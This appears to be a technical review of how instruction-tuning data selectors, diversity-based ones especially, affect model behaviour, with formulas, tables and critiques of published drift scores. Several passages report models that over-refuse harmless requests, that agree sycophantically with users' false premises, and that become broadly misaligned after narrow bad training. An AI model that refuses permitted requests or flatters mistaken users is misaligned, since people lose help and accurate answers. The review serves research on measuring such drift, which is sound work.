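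NovelSum's average correlation with performance was 0.97 on LLaMA. On Qwen, across 25 datasets, it was 0.90, compared with 0.08 for facility location. The correlation depends on NovelSum's settings. On LLaMA, raising the density exponent from 0.5 to 1 reduced it to 0.76, and removing the closeness weights reduced it to 0.55.

The datasets also include easy cases, such as heavily duplicated datasets (one group has only 100 distinct examples) and random samples from single sources like Alpaca and Dolly. Average performance ranged from −1.35 for the group with 100 distinct examples to 1.32 for the best established selector, but random selection and the four established diversity methods all scored between 1.05 and 1.32. A correlation over the full range therefore mostly shows that NovelSum separates poor datasets from good ones, although it also ranked these five methods nearly correctly on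 LLaMA.

### Pools of millions

Ivison and colleagues compared nine methods on much larger pools, but none was a diversity selector like those above. The closest was balanced random selection, which draws equal numbers of examples from each source collection.

"Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning" compared ways of choosing 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool of 5.8 million. Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on each selection and scored by its average on seven tests. Random selection scored 44.5 and balanced random selection 47.5. Only two methods beat balanced random selection, and both looked for examples similar to a small set of sample questions from the target tests. One used a standard embedding model and scored 48.0. The other, RDS+, used the internal representations of the model about to be trained and scored 50.9, which also beat the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture (49.5). Selecting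 the examples with the highest loss scored 36.6.

Some selectors performed worse with a larger pool. When the pool for single-task selection grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million examples, with the budget fixed at 10,000, the average score for highest-loss selection fell from 34.2 to 30.4, while the average for RDS+ rose from 46.4 to 50.5. Even RDS+ improved results enough to justify its compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more.

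In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, by contrast, no method consistently beat random selection by more than a point on average, even when only 10,000 examples were selected, so a small budget is not enough to give these methods an advantage.

Several differences between the experiments help explain why selecting for diversity only sometimes helps, and the most important is probably how redundant the pool is. Wang and colleagues saw a clear gain on Alpaca and hardly any on the more varied UltraChat, and they suggest that random selection after basic deduplication may be enough for a varied pool. The results from Ivison and colleagues fit this. Balancing the sources raised the average by 3 points on the Tülu 2 pool, which two collections dominate, but by only 0.1 (74.7 against 74.6) on the Tülu 3 pool, with a newer model and 939,000 selected examples. DEITA's results fit less well, since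 its filter gained about as much on the better pool (0.35) as on the more redundant one (0.34).

Bukharin and colleagues found that QDIT helped most when the training set was small. This makes sense because QDIT covers regions of the data that a small random sample might miss, while a larger random sample would reach many of them anyway.

The results also depend on whether the developer knows what the model will be used for. RDS+ does well when it has examples from the target tests. When Ivison and colleagues replaced these with ordinary user conversations, its average fell to 47.8, barely above the 47.5 for balanced random selection. Using difficult chat prompts as the target worked well on the Tülu 2 pool (50.4). On the Tülu 3 pool, the same approach gave the highest AlpacaEval score (84.5) but an average of only 67.3, largely because scores on two tests of reading and question answering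 fell sharply. When the target is unknown, choosing a varied subset at least avoids selecting data for the wrong target.

### Several stages of training

Developers often fine-tune a model in stages, for instance on general instructions and then on mathematics and code. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (May 2026) examines whether a selector that helps at one stage makes the next stage harder. The same three researchers wrote the July 2026 behaviour study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

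The main experiment has five stages: general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. Each selector keeps 25% of the data. The diversity selector uses farthest-first traversal or clustering to pick examples that are spread out in embedding space. Training uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original parameters fixed.

| Selector | Current stage | Early learning on next stage | Forgetting | Shifted tests | Worst task |
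|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| Quality | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 50.2 | 44.9 |
| Loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 48.1 | 43.2 |
| Gradient | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 46.5 | 41.7 |

Forgetting is the average drop from the best earlier score on previous stages, so lower is better. The selectors that did best on the current stage led to the most forgetting. Diversity-based selection beat random selection on every measure, but by less than two points on each score. The gap in forgetting was 0.5, about as large as the variation between runs. The advantage of diversity-based selection on a combined long-term score was similar at budgets of 10%, 25% and 50%.

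The three researchers call diversity "necessary but not sufficient". In their example, a selector choosing from a pool of only mathematics can vary the type and difficulty of the problems and still make the model behave worse in code or safety. This is a good argument against relying on diversity within a single pool. But their results don't show that diversity is necessary, since random selection came close without any diversity rule.

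The paper does not describe its experiment precisely enough for another team to repeat it exactly, so its numbers call for caution. It identifies the model only as "an 8B-class open LLM", lists alternative datasets for some stages and describes parts of the procedure as an "intended implementation".

### What the studies measured

None of these six studies reports a refusal rate or a sycophancy score. One reports a measure of style, the average length of answers.

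| Study | Main outcome measures | Closest measure to refusal, sycophancy or style |
|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Judged wins, reward score, six benchmarks | Reward for helpfulness and harmlessness together |
| Liu and colleagues | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, four benchmarks | Truthfulness about common misconceptions |
| Wang and colleagues | AlpacaEval, five benchmarks | Average length of answers |
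| Yang and colleagues (NovelSum) | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | None |
| Ivison and colleagues | Seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages, code, reading and chat | None |
| *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* | Task scores, speed of later learning, forgetting, shifted tests | A safety stage without a separate refusal score |

The reward score in the QDIT experiments does not measure refusal separately. The reward model's training included harmlessness, but a higher score could mean either that a model refuses more harmful requests or that it gives more helpful answers to ordinary ones. The truthfulness test in the DEITA experiments, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, not whether it gives in to a user who insists on one. Its results were also mixed. Compared with random selection, the full DEITA selector lowered the score from 57.4 to 55.0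 on LLaMA-1 and raised it from 44.8 to 54.6 on LLaMA-2.

In the DPP experiments on Alpaca, models trained on random subsets averaged 90 tokens per answer. A DPP on instruction embeddings gave 88, close to what would be expected under the strong claim about diversity. A DPP on scaled gradients gave 104, and one on unscaled gradients gave 34, with a win rate of only 8%. All three methods selected for diversity, so diversity alone did not keep answer length steady. On UltraChat the differences were smaller, with averages of 211, 217 and 197 tokens against 213 for random selection.

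The NovelSum comparison provides little evidence about short answers, because Yang and colleagues removed every example of fewer than 256 tokens before selecting data. They did this because short examples were often of low quality and lay far from the others in embedding space. The filter presumably also removed many brief factual answers and one-line refusals.

"Robustness" therefore has a limited meaning in this literature. In the QDIT experiments, it means better answers on the 10% of prompts where a model does worst, which can differ between models. In the long-term study, it means the average score on held-out tests or tests with a different mix of tasks. Researchers also call a method robust when it works across several data pools or when its results change little with its settings. None of these meanings includes consistently refusing harmful requests, resisting pressure from a mistaken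 user or keeping a stable style.

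## Why covering topics need not cover behaviour

With so few direct measurements of behaviour, the belief that semantic diversity keeps it steady rests mainly on an argument with four premises:

1. A diverse subset covers the embedding space, so every region of the pool has a representative.
2. Embeddings reflect behaviour, so responses that differ in behaviour lie in different regions.
3. A subset that covers every behaviour also keeps each behaviour's share of the pool.
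4. A model trained on the subset behaves in line with those shares.

The strong claim about diversity follows if all four are true, but if any one is false, a subset can cover every topic and still change how the model answers.

### Covering the space

Similarity filters and online selectors may leave much of the pool uncovered. Even if a selector covers the pool, so that every example lies within some radius of a selected one, it covers the pool's behaviours only if examples within that radius of each other show the same behaviour.

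A user might write that Sydney is the capital of Australia and ask which museums to visit there. One response in the pool praises the plan and lists five museums. Another explains that the capital is Canberra and lists the same five. The two responses share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings are probably close together. If they are 0.1 apart and the covering radius is 0.3, a selector can keep either one and still cover both. With a budget of 10%, each selected example represents ten on average, so such choices are common.

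### What embeddings reflect

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how well embeddings separate topics and formats. They sorted a large collection of web pages into 24 topics, such as health and history, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Format here covers a page's style, intent and venue. They also embedded the pages, grouped the embeddings into 24 clusters and compared these with each taxonomy by normalised mutual information:

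NMI(C, T) = 2 × I(C; T) / (H(C) + H(T)),

where I is the information that two ways of sorting share and H is the entropy of each. The result is 0 for unrelated sortings and 1 for identical ones.

The clusters matched topics with a score of 0.46 but formats with only 0.13. Topics and formats scored 0.10 against each other, so the clusters matched formats hardly better than the topic labels did. Using 576 clusters instead of 24 changed the scores by no more than 0.03. Selecting data from such clusters therefore gives a fair amount of control over subject but little over format. Chatbot answers presumably vary less in format than web pages do, which would make their format even harder to recover by clustering.

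*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. It assumes that a topic model generates the text, so each document is a mixture of topics. Each topic has a central point in embedding space, and every document's embedding lies in the region between these points. Under this model, spreading a subset evenly over the space would vary only the mixture of topics. Real responses also differ in ways that topics don't explain, so the result is at best an approximation.

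An embedding can also contain information that barely affects distances. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested this with positive and negative sentences from film reviews and 11 embedding models. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the embeddings, identified the sentiment with up to 91.3% accuracy. Moghadasi then calculated

gap = average similarity of pairs with the same sentiment − average similarity of pairs with opposite sentiment.

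The gap in cosine similarity was only 0.003–0.064. Cosine similarity adds up contributions from every dimension, and the direction that separates positive from negative accounted for just 2.4–6.7% of the variance in the four models for which Moghadasi gives a figure. This matters because most selectors compare distances and do not train a probe.

The small gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because topic itself reaches only 0.02–0.08 on the same measure. In a more informative test, Moghadasi ranked sentences by their similarity to a given sentence and scored how consistently those with the same sentiment came first. The model with the most accurate probe scored 64.3, while a random order would score about 50. So sentiment affects which texts are neighbours, but not by much.

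Stance, the side a text takes, is closer to sycophancy than sentiment is. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested embedding models on retrieving arguments that support or attack a given claim. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved concerned the right claim but took the wrong side. Deleting a word like "supporting" from the request changed its similarity to these arguments by only 0.036 on average.

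Further training on stance reduced this error to 2%, but in another test, the share of retrieved arguments that took the right side on the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse". Moghadasi found a similar trade-off. Adding a small network trained to separate sentiments greatly improved the sentiment ranking, but the most compact version lost 38–41 points on a standard test of semantic similarity. A developer who wants one embedding to reflect both subject and attitude may have to lose some accuracy on one of them.

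Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *TATA*, avoided the problem by training two embeddings. The topic-aware embedding places passages on similar topics close together, while the topic-agnostic one groups texts by stance, whatever their topic. Training the second required thousands of examples with stance labels, which they paraphrased to produce more. Combining the two embeddings raised the score for detecting stance on topics absent from the training data from 0.723 to 0.771, out of a maximum of 1. The results suggest that separating topic from stance is useful, but Hanley and Durumeric did not test how much an ordinary embedding already reflects stance.

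Other research shows that embeddings reflect style to some degree. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) took 73 texts each from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's *Novels in Three Lines*, which reports on many subjects in one ironic style. They had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's stories in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's styles. This let them vary topic and style separately and measure how far the embeddings spread out in each case.

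Icard and colleagues found that when the topics varied, varying the styles as well spread the embeddings further in all 12 models. When every text was about the bus incident, the results were mixed, and for English, varying the styles significantly reduced the spread in six of the 12 models. This second comparison is the relevant one for choosing between responses on the same topic. Topic also had more effect than style in nine of the 12 models for French and 11 for English, even though Queneau's styles differ far more than typical chatbot answers do. But the corpus was small, and they measured these distances after compressing the embeddings to two dimensions.

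Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, provides stronger evidence that embedding distances reflect wording and length. For each of thousands of texts, a language model wrote a near-copy with one fact changed and a faithful rewrite in a different style, which was about five times as long on average. A small general-purpose embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. Longer rewrites also tended to do worse. A selector using such embeddings would probably treat a short and a long answer to the same question as somewhat different.

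Style mattered much less when the texts differed in content. On a separate dataset, the same model rated a restyled version of a text as more similar to the original than a text with different content 99.87% of the time. Adeola then trained the model to ignore style, which raised the average similarity between differently styled versions of a text from 0.79 to 0.96. The original embeddings therefore contained some information about style, and a developer who adopts style-invariant embeddings to improve topic coverage would lose part of it.

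Two further studies found that general-purpose embeddings reflect style only weakly. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.1–0.2 between stylistic features and the spread of embeddings, and differences in topic may explain part of these correlations. In *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, general-purpose sentence embedders performed about as well as methods without neural networks and worse than models trained on style.

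The second premise is therefore partly true, and probably truer for some behaviours than for others. Length affects the distances between embeddings. Refusals often use stock phrases ("I can't help with that"), so an embedding of the response may well group them together. A response that agrees with a mistaken user can use nearly the same words as one that corrects them, and the results on stance suggest that embeddings separate the two poorly.

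### Selectors that embed only the prompt

Everything so far assumes that the selector embeds the response. If it embeds only the instruction, as QDIT does, a refusal and a full answer to the same prompt get the same embedding. Such a selector can preserve a behaviour only to the extent that the prompt predicts it.

A prompt often predicts refusal well, since most responses to requests for nerve agents will be refusals, but it predicts less in borderline cases. If a pool combines two collections, one may contain a refusal to explain how to kill a stuck process and the other a helpful answer. Length depends partly on the request and partly on who or what wrote the response. A false claim in a prompt creates an opportunity for sycophancy, but the prompt doesn't show whether the response agreed with the claim. Suppose that 1,000 prompts contain false claims and half of the responses correct them.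 A selector meant to keep 10% of these prompts could keep exactly 100 and still keep none of the corrections.

Li and colleagues found that varying instructions is no substitute for varying responses. They raised token diversity from the lowest to the highest level they could reach, in datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples. The fitted chat score rose by about 5–10 points, depending on dataset size, when they did this for responses, and fell by about 2–5 points when they did it for instructions. These scores measure how often a judge preferred the model's answers, so they don't show which behaviours changed.

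### Keeping each behaviour's share

One refusal is enough for a subset to include refusals, but keeping their share requires the right number of them. Zeng and colleagues express the change in an attribute's average as

average in selected data = average in pool + Σ (wᵢ − 1/N) × aᵢ,

where N is the number of examples in the pool, aᵢ is the value of the attribute for example i (1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, for instance) and wᵢ is the selection weight. The weights add up to 1. If a selector keeps n examples and uses each equally, the weight is 1/n for those it keeps and 0 for the rest. The sum is zero whenever the weights are uncorrelated with the attribute, and random selection achieves this on average.

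For example, a pool might contain 1,000 examples, with 200 on each of five topics. In every topic, 80% of the responses agree with the user and 20% correct the user. A selector takes the 20 highest-scoring examples from each topic. It gives friendly answers slightly higher quality scores, so 18 of the 20 responses in each topic agree with the user. Each topic still makes up a fifth of the data, as in the pool, but the share of responses that agree has risen from 80% to 90%.

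The formula gives the same answer. The 90 selected examples of agreement each add 1/100 − 1/1,000 = 0.009, for a total of 0.81. The 710 unselected ones each subtract 0.001, for a total of 0.71, which leaves a difference of 0.10. The enrichment ratio is only 90/80 = 1.125 for agreement, but it is 10/20 = 0.5 for corrections, so the model gets half as many examples of disagreeing with a user as it would from a random subset of the same size.

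Balancing the topics can also change behaviour without any quality score. Suppose that a pool has ten topics. One of them, on drugs and poisons, makes up 5% of the examples, and 60% of its responses are refusals. In the other nine topics, 1% are refusals. The pool's overall share of refusals is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.95%.

If the selector gives all ten topics equal weight and chooses at random within each, the share becomes

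0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 1% = 6.9%.

The enrichment ratio is about 1.75, even though the rate of refusal within each topic has not changed.

The total change can be split into these two effects:

change = Σ (sₜ − pₜ) × rₜ + Σ sₜ × (qₜ − rₜ).

Both sums are over topics. For each topic t, pₜ is its share of the pool and sₜ is its share of the selected data. The attribute's rate within topic t is rₜ in the pool and qₜ after selection. In the agreement example, the left-hand sum is zero and the right-hand sum is 10 percentage points. In the refusal example, the left-hand sum is 2.95 points and the right-hand sum is zero.

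A selector that keeps the pool's topic shares and chooses at random within each topic makes both sums zero on average. Ordinary random selection does too, so fixing the topic shares only reduces chance error. For samples of 1,000 from a large pool like the one with refusals, the standard deviation of the refusal share would be about 0.62 percentage points with random selection and 0.46 with fixed topic shares. This reduction is much smaller than the 2.95-point rise in the refusal share caused by equal weighting.

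Many selectors choose examples within each topic by quality score, and these scores usually favour some forms of text over others. Wettig and colleagues found that one quality filter for pre-training data over-represented certain formats.

An embedding that reflects behaviour more accurately helps only if the selector is also designed to preserve the pool's proportions. A selector that draws equally from each cluster would still over-represent a small cluster of refusals, however cleanly the embedding separated it.

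### From training data to behaviour

A behaviour's share of the data can differ from the rate at which the trained model shows it, because SFT, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, fits the model to the selected responses given each prompt. In the agreement example, the typical response to a given kind of prompt has changed, so a model that fits the data well will agree more often. In the refusal example, 60% of responses about drugs and poisons are still refusals, as are 1% of the other responses, so a model that fitted these rates perfectly would behave just like one trained on a random subset.

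Real models fit small datasets imperfectly, and training on one kind of prompt can change how they respond to another. For example, training on more refusals of questions about poisons could make a model refuse more questions about cleaning products. So equal weighting can still cause drift, but we can't infer how much from the increase in refusals from 3.95% to 6.9% of the data.

Zeng and colleagues also derive an approximation for a single training step:

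drift ≈ −η × J × (average gradient of selected data − average gradient of random subset),

where η is the size of the step and J converts small changes in the parameters into changes in behaviour. Two selectors can do equally well on a task while their average gradients differ in a direction that affects, say, refusal. If examples with the same attribute also have similar gradients, the drift has an upper limit:

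size of drift ≤ η × ‖J‖ × Σ Δₖ × ‖gₖ‖ + a small error.

Δₖ is the difference in attribute group k's share between the two datasets, and gₖ is the group's average gradient. Under this assumption, matching all the shares makes the drift small. But the result covers only one step, and a large difference in shares does not guarantee a large drift, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the drift. Zeng and colleagues say they checked the assumption about gradients, but they give no figures.

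*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) suggests that the assumption can fail badly. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training on bad data from a narrow area, such as incorrect medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers in unrelated contexts. Removing 20% of the bad examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which examples were removed. The same number was removed in both cases, so the share of bad examples cannot explain the difference. The researchers chose which examples to remove by estimating their influence on the model, and a selector that ignores influence would probably produce less extreme results.

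In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the loss-based selector over-represented refusals, yet the resulting model refused fewer harmful requests than the random baseline. Ye and colleagues could build thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that changed apparently unrelated behaviour, so matching a list of known attributes does not rule out drift in attributes the list leaves out.

### One manner across many topics

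Topic variety could even make drift worse. Suppose that every response in a subset begins by praising the user's question. If all the examples are about cooking, the model may learn to praise only people who ask about cooking, but if they cover fifty subjects, the praise is one of the few things they share, so the model may learn to praise everyone.

Most of the evidence for this kind of learning comes from skills. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) describes models that learned to replace one piece of a string with another according to an instruction. Some models trained only on inputs with a fixed number of places where the rule applied, and others on a mixture of inputs with 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 such places. The tests used anything from 1 to 20. The accuracies show how much the mixture helped:

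| Different instructions in training | Fixed number of places | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 71–88% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 28–71% | 94% |
| 500 | 0–7% | 62% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% |

Varied inputs helped the models learn the rule in a general form, provided the models also saw enough different instructions. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) reports a similar result for the patterns inside the instructions. Models trained only on strings with repeated characters, only on periodic strings or only on mirrored strings scored zero on less restricted strings, while models trained on all three types could handle them. *Only-IF* (2024) also found that mixing types helped only when the types themselves were rich enough.

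*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports a result closer to a habit of style. Its models learned to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using the commands Up, Down, Left and Right. When the instructions later called for different words, the models kept using the old ones. Replacing the four commands with randomly chosen words in each training example greatly improved performance with new instructions, because the models learned to read the commands from the prompt. By analogy, a flattering opening that appears in every training response would persist on new topics, however diverse the training topics were.

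This analogy has limits, because a model must learn a precise rule to rewrite strings but can flatter everyone without learning to distinguish anything. Emergent misalignment also shows that a trait can spread without varied topics, from data on a single narrow subject. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) argues that the spread depends on how the persona brought out by the training context compares with the model's default persona. The amount of training may matter as well. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied the number of templates used to present each fact and found that the most diverse data worked best only with enough training. When training was short, an intermediate level of diversity worked better.

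The argument also depends on the trait being nearly uniform across the selected examples. A varied subset of an ordinary pool contains both corrections and agreement, and both short and long answers, so the model is trained on both. A random subset of a varied pool also covers many topics, so topic variety alone probably explains little of the difference between a diversity-based selector and the random baseline. The risk is greatest when a selector picks examples from many topics but uses a quality score that favours the same manner in all of them. A developer can also create this combination by hand, as with LIMA, a small curated dataset that pairs varied prompts with responses in a uniform style.

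## The direct test of selectors on behaviour

Zeng and colleagues used several selectors to choose training data from the same pool, fine-tuned the same model on each selection and compared the resulting models' behaviour. The model was the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the pool held about 300,000 examples. Each selector could keep 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the pool, measured in tokens. They trained with LoRA and averaged the main results over three random seeds, which determine chance details of training such as the order of the examples.

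Zeng and colleagues compared random, loss-based, quality-based and diversity-based selection, and a selector they designed to keep behavioural attributes steady. They tested the resulting models on ordinary tasks and on eight behaviours: helpfulness, refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, answer length, truthfulness, sycophancy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

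The budget is measured in tokens, so a selector that favours long answers picks fewer examples. If its examples are 20% longer than average, it picks about 17% fewer.

Zeng and colleagues call their selectors online, but the procedure they describe uses the starting model to choose a subset of the whole pool before training on it, so it is not entirely clear when the selection happened. If they followed that procedure, the results apply directly to the common practice of fixing a subset in advance.

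To sum up all eight behaviours in one number, they define

drift score = √ Σ (drift in the behaviour / σ)², summed over the eight behaviours,

where σ is the standard deviation of that behaviour across models trained on random subsets with different seeds. Suppose that refusal has a σ of 2 points and length a σ of 10 tokens. A selector that raises refusal by 4 points and length by 10 tokens, and changes nothing else, scores √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. Random selection scores zero by definition, since every other selector is compared with it.

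### Results at a 10% budget

| Measure | Random | Loss | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 67.9 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 69.4 |
| Helpfulness win rate (%) | 50.0 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 52.1 |
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 81.2 | 76.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 9.6 | 11.3 | 14.4 | 10.4 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 184 | 202 | 207 | 189 |
| Truthfulness | 42.1 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
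| Sycophancy error | 24.7 | 28.5 | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Drift score | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The study's main claim is that task scores do not determine behaviour, and the best evidence for it is the comparison between the loss-based and quality-based selectors. Their task scores differ by only 0.8 points, but the model trained on high-quality data refused 85.1% of harmful requests, while the one trained on high-loss data refused 76.9%. The first model also refused more harmless requests. Its refusal rate rose by 4.8 points on harmless requests and by 3.9 points on harmful ones.

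Zeng and colleagues also say that selectors with indistinguishable accuracy diverge sharply in refusal, verbosity and sycophancy. Among the ordinary selectors, only the loss-based and quality-based ones have such similar accuracy. Their answers differ by only 5 tokens on average and their sycophancy errors by 1.7 points, so this pair supports the claim about refusal much better than the claims about verbosity and sycophancy. Larger gaps in length and sycophancy at similar accuracy appear only when the comparison includes the selector built to hold behaviour steady.

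The diversity selector was closest to random selection on every measure in the table. It raised refusal of harmful requests by 1.1 points, over-refusal by 0.8, length by 5 tokens and sycophancy error by 0.7. It also improved the task score the least, by 1.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the loss-based selector and 3.7 for the quality-based one.

### What the selectors picked

Zeng and colleagues labelled the selected examples to see whether the data could explain these changes. They computed length directly and used a small classifier for refusals, hedging and the treatment of a user's false premise, passing uncertain cases to a language model. They report agreement with human annotators of 0.86–0.94 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), measured on a few hundred examples per type of attribute. Agreement was lowest for hedging and for correcting a false premise, and the latter is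 the attribute closest to sycophancy.

| Attribute | Loss | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.07 |
| Refusal markers | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Hedging | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Agreement with the premise | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.06 |

These are enrichment ratios, so the quality selector picked long answers 1.68 times as often as random selection would. The diversity selector's ratios are all close to 1, and chance or labelling errors could account for some of the remaining differences. If refusals made up 5% of the pool, a random subset of 30,000 examples would usually have a ratio between about 0.95 and 1.05, which includes the selector's 1.03. A ratio of 1.07 for something as common as long answers would be harder to get by chance.

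The classifier's mistakes need a correction too. Zeng and colleagues estimate

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate).

If the classifier marks 12% of the pool as agreeing with a false premise, with a false positive rate of 3% and a false negative rate of 10%, the true share is about 10.3%. The formula assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on the selected data. If its false positive rate there were 3.5% instead, the calculated ratio of the selected share to the pool share would be about 1.05 even if the true shares were equal. A diversity selector tends to pick unusual texts, and a classifier may well make more mistakes on them. Zeng and colleagues planned to call an enrichment significant only when its confidence interval excludes 1, but their table gives no intervals.

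For sycophancy and answer length, the selectors' ratios rank in the same order as their models' behaviour. The loss-based selector had the highest ratio for premise agreement and produced the most sycophantic model, followed on both measures by quality and then diversity. The order for long answers likewise matches the order for answer length. Refusal does not follow this pattern, because the loss-based selector over-represented refusals by 25% but its model refused 4.3 points fewer harmful requests than the random baseline. This counts against the claim that the attribute mixture predicts the direction of the shift. Every ratio in the table is also above 1, so the ratios alone would predict only that every behaviour increases.

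The exception may arise because a refusal marker doesn't show whether the request was harmful. An instruction-tuned model already refuses most harmful requests, so a response that complies with one has a low probability and a high loss. A refusal of a harmless request also has a high loss. A loss-based selector could therefore select both kinds of response, and a model trained on them would refuse the wrong requests. Over-refusal did rise by 1.7 points in the model trained on the loss-selected data.

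Independent work gives this result some support. Bach and colleagues found that examples with large gradients push a model back towards its pre-trained behaviour. The selector they designed to preserve safety first discards examples with very high or very low loss, so it removes many of the examples that a loss-based selector would choose.

### Diversity selection and topic balancing

Zeng and colleagues also added a constraint to the quality selector that balances the topics of the selected data. This is a different method from the diversity selector, which had low drift. At the 10% budget, the constraint reduced verbosity drift only from 12.3 to 10.8 and total drift from 0.36 to 0.29. The task score barely changed (71.5 against 71.6).

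The table gives no unit for verbosity drift, but the figures are probably percentages, because the quality selector's answers averaged 207 tokens, 12.5% more than the random baseline's 184. If so, topic balancing would shorten the average answer to about 204 tokens. A constraint on style reduced verbosity drift to 4.4.

The two results differ because the diversity selector does not rank answers by quality, so it is unlikely to favour long or cautious answers over short or blunt ones. The topic-balanced selector still ranks answers by quality within each topic, so it still favours long ones. Balancing the topics removed about one-eighth of the extra length, which suggests that most of the rest came from the choice of answers within topics.

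Finer topic categories might remove more of it. Zeng and colleagues' labels have only six subject categories: coding, mathematics, factual questions, advice, creative writing and policy-sensitive requests. "Advice" could cover a one-line tip about removing a stain and a long answer about a tenancy dispute. If the quality selector picked more tenancy disputes, balancing the six categories would not correct the imbalance.

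Low drift from the diversity selector also doesn't show that diversity protects against drift, because random selection doesn't favour any manner of answering, and a selector that ignores manner will stay near it. In the companion paper, *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, the diverse subset was much like a random one in quality and difficulty, which fits this explanation. Its average quality score was 0.64, compared with 0.65 for random selection and 0.83 for quality selection. Its average difficulty was 0.45, compared with 0.42 for random selection and 0.74 for loss-based selection. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so the companion adds no independent support.

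To find out whether diversity protects behaviour, researchers would have to add it to a selector that causes drift. The topic-balancing experiment comes closest to this, and balancing had only a small effect on length. But balancing six labels is cruder than spreading examples over embeddings, which QDIT and DEITA combine with a quality score. Zeng and colleagues' tables include no selector of that kind, although developers would often use one.

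They do describe a control that could separate topics from manner more cleanly. They compare a model trained on a loss-based selector's choices with one trained on a random subset that has the same topic shares. For example, if the selector picks many coding examples, the random subset contains the same share of them. Any remaining difference between the models must come from something other than the balance of topics. They say they ran such controls, but they don't give the results in any of their tables.

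### Larger budgets

All selectors drifted less when they could keep more of the pool.

| Selector | 1% budget | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Quality | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Diversity | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

This is expected, because a selector that keeps the whole pool cannot change the pool's mixture. Drift fell by nearly half between the smallest and largest budgets for all three selectors. At every budget, the diversity selector's drift was 50% to 60% of the quality selector's.

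The sweep also allows a comparison of selectors at similar accuracy. The diversity selector with 25% of the tokens had a task score of 71.3 and a drift score of 0.15, compared with 71.6 and 0.36 for the quality selector with 10%. Random selection with 25% reached a task score of 70.6. A developer who can train on two and a half times as many tokens could get most of the quality selector's accuracy without using a quality score. The sweep includes only the task score and total drift, so it doesn't show whether refusal, length and sycophancy move closer to the random baseline at the same rate.

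### Problems with the drift score

The published drift scores are hard to reconcile with their definition. The score combines eight squared terms, so no single behaviour can contribute more than the total, which is 0.19 for the diversity selector. That selector's model refused harmful requests 1.1 points more often than the random baseline, so σ for that behaviour would have to be at least 5.8 points (1.1 / 0.19).

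The quality selector implies an even stranger σ. It raised refusals of harmless requests by 4.8 points with a total drift of 0.36, so σ must be at least 13.3 points around an average of 9.6%. To produce that spread, the three random-selection models would have needed refusal rates such as 1%, 3% and 25%. For helpfulness, Zeng and colleagues' own selector raised the win rate by 6.1 points with a total drift of 0.13, which implies a σ of at least 47 points. The results table gives deviations only for the task score, and they are 0.3–0.5 points.

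Suppose instead that the definition is right and the scores can be read literally. Two sets of three random-selection runs would still differ by chance. If the runs are independent, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/3 for each behaviour, in units of σ². Summing over eight behaviours gives 5.3, and the square root gives a drift score of about 2.3. Zeng and colleagues pair the seeds across selectors, which should reduce this figure somewhat. But every drift score they report is below 0.6, so a literal reading would mean that none of the selectors changed behaviour by more than chance.

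They probably used a different scale. Averaging the eight squared terms instead of adding them would reduce the minimum deviations by a factor of 2.8, but the minimums would still be 4.7 points for refusals of harmless requests and 17 for helpfulness. They don't tabulate σ for any behaviour, so readers can't recalculate the scores.

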